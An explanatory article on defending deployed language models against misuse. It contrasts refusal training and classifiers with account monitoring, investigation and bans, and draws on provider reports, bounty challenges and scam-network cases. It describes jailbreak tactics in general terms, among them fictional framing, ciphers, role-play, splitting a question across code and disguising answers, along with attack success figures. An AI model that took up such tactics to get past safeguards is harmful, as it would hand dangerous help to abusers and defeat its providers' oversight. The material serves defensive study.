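# Prevention versus detection and response in defending deployed language models against misuse

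## What prevention and detection mean for a deployed language model

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary language. Most people who use a powerful model reach it on a company's servers and never have a copy of their own. They use a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send requests and receive answers. A model offered this way is deployed, and the company that offers it is the provider. Because every request passes through the provider's servers, the provider can refuse a request, record it, or close the account that sent it.

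*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, defines misuse as a user's intentional use of an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. It separates misuse from misalignment, where the system itself knowingly causes the harm. A safeguard is any measure a provider takes against misuse.

Prevention stops harmful help before it reaches the user. In detection and response, the provider finds abuse after it has happened, then acts on the account, the group behind it and the weakness it exploited. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, a GPT-4-era overview for policymakers, makes a similar distinction between "purely preventative" techniques, such as refusal training and filters, and monitoring, which lets a developer respond to a first case of misuse by warning, limiting or banning the user. *Activating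 AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a three-part approach: making the system much harder to trick, noticing when somebody has found a way to trick it, and using that knowledge to improve the defences.

Prevention and detection both depend on the provider running the model. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and changing a few lines of code is often enough to switch off its filters, as Clifford points out. Nobody can then reliably oversee its use.

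### One request, from sign-up to repair

Suppose a man wants a hosted model to write a program that steals passwords saved in other people's browsers. Providers do not run every layer of defense for every kind of harm, but a request like his could meet the following.

He first needs an account. In *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic reports defences that block fraudulent account creation. A provider can go further and verify the customer's identity, a check that banks call know-your-customer (KYC). For models with dangerous capabilities, Shah and colleagues suggest asking for government-issued identification, consulting lists of known terrorists and screening the customer's past queries. None of these checks shows what the man is about to ask, and with a valid card and no history he looks like any other programmer.

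An input classifier is a model that reads a user's request and labels it as harmful or harmless, usually by giving it a score. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test for the languages and cultures of Southeast Asia, the most common arrangement is to block a harmful prompt before it reaches the main model and return a fixed refusal. In its comparison, blocking made responses safer but left noticeably more prompts without a useful reply. Two gentler methods, adding a cautionary instruction to the prompt and rewriting harmful parts of the output, did better overall. The amount of computation also matters, since the classifier has to read every user's traffic. Anthropic's classifiers process trillions of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) therefore proposes probes, small classifiers that use the main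 model's internal activations as input, which avoids a second full reading of the text.

If the prompt gets through, the main model may still refuse. Developers teach it to refuse after its general training, using either sample refusals to imitate or pairs of answers in which the harmless one is labeled as better. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that refusal training is shallow, including a finding that most of its effect is on the first few tokens of the reply.

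So the man rewords his request. He might say that he is writing a scene for a film, switch to another language, or hide the question inside a mathematics problem. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Many jailbreaks work for one question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on nearly any forbidden request in a domain, which makes it far more useful to someone with a long project. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, in which 339 participants got past an early version of the company's classifiers on the first question and four of them got answers to all eight.

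If his rewording works and the model begins to write, an output classifier can still read the answer. The answer is harder to disguise than the question, because working password-stealing code looks malicious even when the prompt, about a film scene, may look innocent. The Constitutional Classifiers that Anthropic deployed with its model Claude Opus 4 read both inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of content. At first they covered only biological weapons, so they would not have applied to the man's request. For spam and malware, Anthropic describes a milder step, in which a classifier's alarm adds instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that accompanies every conversation, to steer the reply. In a narrow set of cases, the company stops the reply altogether. A provider could also switch the conversation to a weaker model, an option listed by Shah and colleagues, and keep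 learning what the man is after.

If all of this fails and the program appears on his screen, the provider cannot take it back. But he has not stolen any passwords yet. The time to impact, which runs from the first useful answer to the harm, may be minutes or months. The provider's response time runs from the first sign of abuse to the action that stops it. Detection helps the victims to the extent that the provider acts before the harm occurs.

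How a provider can respond to misuse depends on the telemetry it has kept, meaning its logs of prompts, outputs, accounts, payments and network addresses. When a user comes in through another firm's application, the provider may see only that firm's account. Anthropic therefore advises firms that build on its API to store an identifier with each call and to consider assigning one to each user, so that they can find both the offending text and the person who sent it. Retention rules and privacy limit how much a provider can monitor.

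Later review works on these logs. Anthropic runs classifiers offline, after the conversation, and reports that they perform better than the real-time ones because they can use more computation when nobody is waiting for an answer. However, they cannot intervene right away. Offline classifiers can also examine more than one conversation. In what Anthropic calls hierarchical summarization, a model summarizes individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, looking for conduct that breaks the rules only in aggregate. For example, one question about how browsers store passwords could be homework, but that explanation is hard to believe for forty such questions in a week, mixed with others about evading antivirus software.

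Human reviewers get involved near the end of the process. In describing its work against child sexual exploitation, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says its experts review material only when a classifier has flagged potential abuse. On violence, OpenAI says a second look is useful because automated systems may pick up a signal of concern without fully capturing intent or nuance.

If the reviewers conclude that the man broke the rules, the provider warns him, limits or suspends his account, or bans him. When OpenAI finds an offence that merits a ban, it may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop him from opening new ones. He can appeal. OpenAI can also block a single end user of an API customer by identifier, after which all requests to GPT-5 under that identifier fail. It has applied such blocks to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. If a firm's users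 break the rules repeatedly, the whole organisation can lose access.

Banning an attacker doesn't stop others from using the same wording, so the last step is to repair the defenses. In one method, which Anthropic calls "jailbreak proliferation", a language model generates many variants of the observed attack, and engineers train a classifier to block inputs that resemble them. In the company's own tests, this substantially reduced the success of similar attacks and, to a lesser degree, of dissimilar ones. Anthropic reports that it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that an attack that exposes a fundamental flaw may take weeks or months to address. Defenders can also share threat intelligence from the investigation, meaning knowledge of who attacks, how, and with which accounts and infrastructure.

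### Blocking and flagging

A classifier can serve either prevention or detection and response, depending on how its output is used. A classifier that blocks counts as prevention because it acts before delivery, even though it also detects something. The same classifier, with the same score for the same prompt, belongs to detection and response when it only raises a flag for someone to examine later. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an input classifier that supplies only a safety signal. Whoever runs the application chooses whether to allow the prompt, block it, ask for clarification, log it for telemetry or pass it to a human reviewer, so one firm could use the classifier for prevention while another uses an identical copy for detection and response.

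Timing also settles most of the other doubtful cases. Steering a reply is prevention because it changes the answer before the user has it. An identity check is prevention, although it concerns a person, because it comes before any harmful answer. A ban is less obvious, since it also prevents the user's future requests, but it counts as response because the provider imposes it for what the user has already done.

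Prevention and detection also support each other. When an input filter repeatedly blocks a user's prompts, the provider has a reason to look at the account, even if no harmful answer got out. Earlier findings about a user can also change what the model refuses. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI explains that its GPT-6 Astra model refuses a broader range of risky requests about computer security from accounts the company has assessed as higher risk.

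Anthropic expects that a person without expertise who wanted to build a biological or chemical weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. A classifier that blocks the twentieth query has prevented that answer, but the user already has the first nineteen. The distinction between prevention and detection therefore applies to each answer separately, and a provider that is too late to prevent one answer may still be in time to stop the project.

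### Recall and false positives

Two numbers describe how well a classifier works, whether it blocks or flags. Recall is the share of abuse it finds. The false positive rate is the share of harmless use it wrongly classifies as abuse.

A hypothetical service handles 100,000 conversations a day, of which 100 are abusive. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, so it catches 90 of the abusive conversations and misses 10. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about one in twelve of the 1,089 flagged conversations is abusive. The operator can raise the score at which the classifier flags a conversation. If recall then falls to 60% and the false positive rate to 0.1%, the classifier catches 60 abusive conversations, misses 40 and flags about 100 harmless ones.

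The harm these errors do depends on how the operator uses the label. If the classifier blocks at the first setting, 999 people with harmless questions get a refusal that day and 10 abusers get through. If it only flags, the harmless users may notice nothing, because a reviewer can dismiss the alarm. But reviewers have to read 1,089 conversations, and all 100 abusers have already received whatever the model gave them. An operator can combine the two by blocking conversations with high scores and sending those with intermediate scores to reviewers.

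Shah and colleagues describe the same trade-off between how much misuse a provider catches and the burden on everyone else, and they also count delay and expense as part of that burden. OpenAI expected to err on the strict side with Astra and warned customers that its checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work.

### Two professions and their questions

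The people who work on these layers come from different fields. Researchers in machine learning robustness study how a model behaves when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. They began largely with image classifiers, which small, deliberate changes to a picture can mislead. They carried over the standard remedy, adversarial training, which involves searching for inputs that break the model, training it to handle them, and searching again. Their tests check whether the model can be broken. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one set of trials in which an automated attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the model succeeds only if it withholds unsafe help in every one. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers that surround it in production, and it notes that these tests measure one of several layers. The attacker in such a test also has no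 payment card, past conversations or account to lose.

Security teams and trust-and-safety teams, the staff who police conduct on online platforms, developed their methods by dealing with network intrusions, fraud and abusive posts. They focus on who is abusing a system and how soon they can stop them, so they track accounts and groups and measure response time in hours. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes this work as a cycle of detecting, investigating, attributing, disrupting, strengthening and sharing. The work also uncovers misuse that testing the model alone would miss. OpenAI first aimed its detection and response for GPT-3 and Codex, two early models, at dangers it anticipated, including misleading political content and malware. It then found that people were also using the models to write spam for dubious medical products and to role-play racist fantasies.

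Large providers employ both robustness researchers and security teams. Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team studies jailbreak robustness, automated attacks and monitoring techniques, and works closely with a broader organisation that builds deployment infrastructure and maintains the rules for users. Robustness researchers see a successful jailbreak as the failure their work was supposed to rule out, whereas security teams see it as the moment to start measuring their response time. Security teams have long designed systems on the assumption that some defence has already failed, a doctrine they call "assume breach".

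## The case for a model that cannot be jailbroken

Robustness researchers want a model that never gives harmful help, no matter how or how often a user asks. Nobody has built one yet. The first reason to keep trying is that a provider cannot recall an answer once the user has it. A ban closes the account, but the user keeps the text and can follow it, sell it or post it. If he already has a complete method for making a poison, banning him within the hour does little more good than banning him a month later.

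Some harms also need only one success. A spammer has to come back for help every day, so a provider that stops most of his requests stops most of his spam. But blocking most of a poisoner's requests may not stop him, because he needs only one method that works. If attacks get past a filter 4.4% of the time, as Anthropic has reported for one of its own, and each try is independent, an attacker has a slightly better than even chance of getting through at least once in sixteen tries (1 − 0.956¹⁶ ≈ 0.51).

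Refusal works even when the provider knows nothing about the user. Someone with a false name, a stolen card and no history gets the same answer as anyone else, because the answer depends only on the request. A filter has to read every message, but the provider can discard each one immediately and never link it to a person. Finding abusive users, by contrast, requires keeping logs that cover all users.

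Jailbreaks can also spread quickly. A jailbreak is usually a piece of text, so one person can find it and post it, and thousands of others can paste it into the same model that evening. Reviewers who work through accounts one at a time would immediately fall behind. If the model resists that text, the jailbreak fails for everyone who tries it.

### How refusals and filters work

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Refusal training adjusts the model's parameters so that the opening words of a refusal become the likely continuation after a harmful request. The model still has the knowledge needed to answer, and jailbreaks succeed when the adjustment doesn't carry over to a new wording of the request.

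Adversarial training tries to close such gaps by looking for them. In symbols, the developer wants the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in A(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

where x is a training example, y the correct response, A(x) the set of disguised versions an attacker might use, and L a measure of how wrong the model's response is. The inner step finds the worst disguise and the outer step trains the model to handle it. For pictures, researchers can define A(x) exactly, for instance as every image that differs from the original by no more than a tiny amount at each pixel. Nobody can write down A(x) for language. It would have to include translations, riddles, invented codes and questions scattered through a computer program, so the training covers only the disguises that the developer thought of or that an automated search turned up.

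A trained classifier adds a separate obstacle. Because it only does labelling, it can be smaller than the main model, and engineers can replace it without retraining anything else. The attacker needs a prompt that gets the main model to answer and also looks harmless to the classifier. Disguises heavy enough to get past the classifier often confuse the main model.

### Constitutional Classifiers

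Anthropic has published the most detailed test of this approach. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to stop universal jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reason that a novice gains real ability only if the model's answers are specific, cover the vast majority of the steps where he needs help, and are reliable, since he cannot check the chemistry himself. A universal jailbreak would give him answers that meet all three conditions.

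The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules that names permitted and restricted content. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes questions under each rule, then harmful and harmless answers. The researchers expand this set by translating the examples, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also prompt a model to invent new attacks. They then train an input classifier and an output classifier on these examples and on a pool of ordinary harmless text, which keeps false positives down. When a new threat appears, they can edit the rules and generate new data.

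The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen, so after each token t it estimates the probability p_t that the whole answer will be harmful. Its training loss is the sum of the cross-entropy errors of these estimates against the true label, plus a term that preserves its ability to predict text. Once the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer mid-sentence.

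The published results come from different versions of the system, and the version that people attacked for longest was far too strict to sell, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) attacking this prototype, with bounties of up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered ten forbidden questions. They submitted 113 reports. None got all ten answers at even half the detail of an unguarded model, and none matched the unguarded model's full detail on more than five. One report seemed to succeed on all ten questions, but the researchers traced it to a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier raised a flag.

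Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations of defences. A model with no safety training gave harmful detail in response to about 16% of them, a low figure because many participants had changed the meaning of the question to get it past the filters. Refusal training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

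A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, was practical to deploy. On 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, the success rate fell from 86% with refusal training alone to 4.4% with the classifiers. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, too small a change to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations, although the rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the model took 23.7% more compute.

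Anthropic's post on the same work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives more detail on the public challenge. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their four methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline. The successful tricks included ciphers, role-play and replacing the name of the nerve agent soman with "water". Participants had two advantages that a criminal would lack. An automatic grader rated the model's answers immediately, and Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged all week.

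The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the original bounty counted only universal jailbreaks, because a method that got answers to only some of the questions would still expose a gap. The researchers' account of what a novice needs is a reasonable answer for weapons that take many steps. It doesn't cover harms that take only one or two, such as the password-stealing program, for which the man needed one good reply.

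### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) begins with attacks on the older design, which revealed two weaknesses. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a forbidden question through a block of computer code and ask the model to assemble them, so that the input classifier never received the question whole. He could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling the reagents food flavourings, so that the output classifier did not flag it. Such attacks also make the model less accurate. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two of them.

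The remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt that produced it. It was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run. A lighter classifier placed in front reduced the compute by screening all traffic and passing on only what looked suspicious. This first stage can tolerate many false alarms because it never refuses anything by itself. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that adds almost no compute. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

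The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak is high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Attack attempts | High-risk jailbreaks found | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
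| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The savings are beyond dispute, but the evidence on robustness is weaker because the counts are so small. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk jailbreaks, so finding only one is encouraging but could be partly luck. That one took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a universal jailbreak of the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak of the two-stage cascade either, but expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

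### The record against it

Pessimism about building a model that cannot be jailbroken comes largely from the history of image classifiers. Shah and colleagues cite a count by Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for breaking other people's defences, of more than 9,000 papers on making image classifiers robust, none of which solved the problem. Anthropic likewise concedes that it knows of no fully robust deep-learning model in production, although researchers described adversarial attacks over ten years ago. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 published defences for language models, most with success rates above 90%.

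It would be a mistake to read this record as proof that filters for weapons questions must fail too.

Anthropic's classifiers have an easier task than the image researchers did, though nobody has shown that it is easy enough to solve. The researchers wanted correct labels for every picture under every small change. The classifiers cover a few narrow topics, can refuse borderline questions with little effect on most users, and succeed if the attacker fails to get a long series of detailed answers.

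Government testers have broken these narrower defences as well. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, though the effort required increased. For two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the first with a publicly known trick and more than 7 hours to break the second with a new one. Both attacks concerned biological misuse, which companies guard against most heavily. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, reports that jailbreaking took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

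In one public competition, more capable models were not noticeably harder to break. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes robustness mostly to the effort and money companies put into their defences.

### Where things stood in late 2026

By the summer of 2026, providers differed widely in how well their models resisted jailbreaks. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a press release from a security research nonprofit, describes a test in which its staff combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost above $14,200. FAR.AI presents this as a minimum standard. The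 attacks were basic and public, so the test did not measure what an inventive expert could do.

Fable 5 had already had trouble with a narrower jailbreak. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Amazon reportedly found a way to make the model search for software vulnerabilities, and on 12 June the US government barred non-citizens from using it. Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. The company called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models did. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model returned with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The episode shows a drawback of relying on defences that ignore who the user is, because when one failed, Anthropic could not keep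 serving the people the government still allowed to use the model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, from September, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It also says the classifiers deliberately block some benign and borderline requests to leave a wider safety margin. In November the company released Fable 5.2, which blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing. Anthropic says its safeguards are as robust as before, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The safeguards still shut out legitimate biologists and security researchers, so organisations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards. Refusing everyone is practical when hardly anyone has a good reason to ask, but in fields where many people do, Anthropic has gone back to checking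 who they are.

Progress can also reverse from one model to the next. In its system card for GPT-6.2, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that it adjusted the models' refusal boundaries after seeing jailbreak resistance get worse. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that, with the biological classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests about evading screening, which earlier models had refused. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every one. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers had made up for the early variant's weaker refusal training.

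Meanwhile, a jailbreak can now give an attacker access to more powerful capabilities. For the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), staff switched off the models' cyber safeguards and had them attack a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and its fastest run cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

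### Prevention or delay

Leading providers do not claim their models are unbreakable. In its card for GPT-5.6, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI describes no single safeguard as sufficient against determined misuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI, has proposed grading jailbreaks instead of treating them all as the same failure. Its draft, as described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, scores each jailbreak from zero to three on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

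Finding a jailbreak takes seven expert hours, but only one person has to do it, and others can then copy the result without repeating the work. This ease of copying is a reason to want an unbreakable model, and it also weakens the claim that a model that is merely hard to break is good enough. The difficulty of finding a jailbreak protects people mainly when the finder keeps the method private or the provider fixes the weakness soon after it becomes public. Making one company's model expensive to break also helps little if a rival's model can be used to do the same damage, since an attacker who would have to spend $14,200 on Fable 5 can spend $58 on Grok 4.5 instead.

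Delaying attackers may be enough to prevent some harms. Instructions for exploiting a software flaw lose most of their value once the software's owners install a fix, so an attacker who gets them a month late may find no vulnerable systems left. Other attackers will give up. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did to jailbreak a model, and a novice who succeeds may get a degraded answer and have no grader to check it.

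Long projects are also harder for attackers, who may need detailed answers at many steps. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a process with N steps, where an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. The chance of getting detailed answers at every step is then 0.6ᴺ, or about 0.6% for ten steps. They offer this only as an illustration, and it assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. A universal jailbreak breaks that assumption, because an attacker who has one can expect it to work at nearly every step. The calculation therefore holds only to the extent that the provider can keep universal jailbreaks rare or short-lived.

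If a danger doesn't fade over time, someone has to use any delay in misuse to improve defences. A recipe for a pathogen will be as deadly next year unless vaccines, screening or something else has improved. The UK AI Security Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when defenders know of a capability and when malicious actors can use it in practice. This period won't last indefinitely, because the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling.

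Someone who spends seven hours on a jailbreak fails repeatedly before succeeding, and a provider that examines the failed attempts has a chance of finding the attacker before one works.

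## The case for finding and stopping abusive users

A filter works on the text in front of it, but much abuse involves text that is harmless in itself. A romance scammer and a man in love may both want a warm letter in good English. If a provider refused both, it would lose many honest customers, and if it helped both, it would assist the scammer. The evidence of the scam lies outside the letter, for instance in messages the scammer sent to thirty other strangers that week under different names.

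Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a large operation of this kind. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played most of the singles. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these invented people talked with at least 25,000 real ones, who had to buy more messages when their quota ran out. The instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation showed the charges or the deception. Skilled attackers can deliberately make misuse hard to see in the same way. When an Iranian operator asked openly for malicious software, Claude refused nine times out of ten, but the safeguards did worse when he broke the work into small web-development tasks.

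### From a tip to a ban

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) follows one investigation through most of the usual steps. The company had shut down a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to run investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate the police.

An investigation starts with a signal. Anthropic says its own team gets signals from automated detection tools, the staff who enforce its rules, intelligence partners and public information. In the Cambodian case the signal was a lead from WhatsApp, one of the messaging services the scammers used to talk to their targets. Other cases begin with a classifier. In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible, and the block led investigators to a platform that was helping virologists get around the company's regional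 restrictions. Payment and network data can also expose abusers. Thousands of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic traced to the Chinese company Alibaba used virtual payment cards, disposable email addresses and residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary home connections.

The next step is to find the other accounts. OpenAI describes the Cambodian accounts as a coordinated network but does not disclose what linked them, presumably because scammers could use that information to avoid detection. Anthropic has disclosed more about some of its cases. It connected about 70 supposedly independent news sites to one operator because they all ran on the same hosting deployment. It also found two Chinese surveillance operations using the same commercial VPN exit, the point where disguised traffic rejoins the open internet. A shared VPN is weak evidence by itself because unrelated people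 use the same ones, so investigators look for several overlaps.

They then looked at what the accounts were doing. OpenAI divides scam activity into three stages, the ping, the zing and the sting. For the ping, or first contact, the Cambodian network wrote social media posts and translated messages to targets. For the zing, or emotional pressure, it used romance, promises of "risk-free" returns and instructions to keep the conversation secret. For the sting, it told victims to pay activation fees or invented fines and to send screenshots as proof. It also generated forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations. Someone who only translates first messages looks harmless, but investigators who can see all the accounts can follow the fraud from start to finish.

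The network also used ChatGPT to manage and recruit workers. Users kept records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and made advertisements offering flights, meals and work permits to people who took "chatter" jobs. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not establish any individual's circumstances, but it warns that people who carry out scams can be victims of trafficking themselves.

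Attribution means working out who is behind the accounts. OpenAI concluded that the network very likely originated in Cambodia and was likely operating in or around Poipet, a border city that public reporting has repeatedly linked to scam compounds. Such hedging is normal because the evidence is usually circumstantial. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes users who claimed to work for a Hong Kong consultancy but wrote in the simplified characters typical of mainland China and were active mostly during mainland office hours. Occasionally the evidence is more direct, as when a user in another Cambodian network gave his occupation as "scammer" while asking for tax advice.

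Attribution also affects how much a provider can shut down. When Anthropic finds accounts that belong to a proxy network, it tries to identify the organisation behind them so that it can act against all the accounts together. In the Cambodian case, OpenAI banned the accounts it had linked to the operation and took unspecified steps to make it harder for the same people to return. It also gave other companies and the authorities indicators, which are details such as web domains, network addresses or account names that they can search for in their own records.

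Finally, the team uses what it has learned to improve detection. After banning a man in Bangladesh who had used 29 accounts to produce fake news, Anthropic expected him to try again. His software always requested 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts, so a new account making the same request would stand out even under a different name. Anthropic says it built detections around the operation's behaviour. This differs from retraining a model to refuse, because a request for 15 headlines is acceptable from anyone else.

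It is hard to know how much harm the Cambodian ban prevented. The scammers' messages suggest that they had contact with hundreds of targets and that some victims lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify this. If the messages are accurate, the ban came too late for those people and protected only the ones the scammers had not yet reached. OpenAI does not give the dates of WhatsApp's lead or the bans, so outsiders cannot work out its response time.

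### What the companies report

OpenAI and Anthropic publish selected investigations as threat reports. OpenAI's February 2026 report contains seven case studies, covering two scams, a suspected attempt to recruit American officials and policy analysts, and four covert influence operations. In one case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT and that the wider effort involved hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The refusal kept ChatGPT from planning the campaign, but OpenAI learned about the wider effort because somebody examined the account.

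OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) is much narrower, covering two groups of accounts, likely from China, that generated posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills and attacking American tariffs. OpenAI placed the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which rates influence operations from one to six by how far they spread. Most of the posts attracted little or no response.

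Anthropic's September report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse involved the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. That may reflect their stricter safeguards, but the cases aren't a representative sample, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and new and says they are not typical.

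These cases support detection most clearly when the provider acts early. A social media company usually finds an influence operation after its posts are circulating, whereas Anthropic may see someone still choosing targets and writing the material. Anthropic banned a firm whose system for profiling people in Iran and the Gulf was still at the pilot stage. It acted too late in Mali, where a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished platform runs on local computers with a local model, so banning the consultant stopped his work with Claude but didn't shut the platform down.

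### Sharing what they find

Abusers often use several companies' products, and each company sees only its own part of the abuse. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another model to suggest replies to its human workers, and a third to make pictures. The platform serving virologists used a competitor's model as a fallback for requests Claude would refuse. If one provider bans such a customer without telling anyone, the customer loses little beyond access to that provider's models.

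Much of the sharing in these cases happened directly. OpenAI began investigating a likely Russian operation aimed at African readers after a lead from Meta, which banned the Facebook pages involved. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an account in Kenya that was producing political tweets in batches of exactly 50. Outside researchers also share leads, as when the investigative group INPACT, with its project All Eyes on Wagner, alerted Anthropic to a Russian operation that fed propaganda to a radio station in the Central African Republic.

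The Frontier Model Forum provides a more formal channel. Its member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about dangers unique to frontier AI, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. One category is vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives examples of the other two: threats, such as attackers' identities and the technical traces they leave, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Romance scams are not unique to frontier AI, so the agreement may not cover much of the Cambodian case.

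The members also use the forum to protect their business. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three rivals share information through it to detect distillation. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part, while Google and Anthropic declined to comment. Distillation costs all three money, so their cooperation is weak evidence that they would share as readily when the victims are members of the public. Sharing remains voluntary, including with governments, and a brief from the Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer frameworks and legal protections to encourage it. The brief also recommends learning from cybersecurity, where threat intelligence sharing is more mature.

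### Catching a bioterrorist with a weak detector

Stopping scammers after they have found some victims is useful, but waiting for victims would be a poor way to deal with biological weapons. In Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris argue that detection could handle even this danger, using models no harder to jailbreak than those available when they wrote it, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.

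They have in mind a small group of people who are not top experts and would get stuck without help. Such a group needs the equivalent of many hours of expert advice, which the authors take to mean hundreds or possibly thousands of queries. Each query gives the company another chance to notice the misuse.

Under their plan, the company would leave dangerous biology out of its main model's training. It would sell a separate model with that knowledge to customers who prove their identity, for instance with a passport, and charge perhaps five times as much to pay for the monitoring. Several monitoring models would check each exchange for signs of bioterrorism or attempted jailbreaks. Some might receive only the question, and others only the answer or a paraphrase with random parts left out, so that one monitor might catch a disguised request that another missed. Human experts would then read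 the most suspicious exchanges. Anyone they caught trying to jailbreak the model would lose access permanently, and the company would also refer anyone seeking a weapon to the FBI. The model would still have refusal training, but the plan doesn't depend on it.

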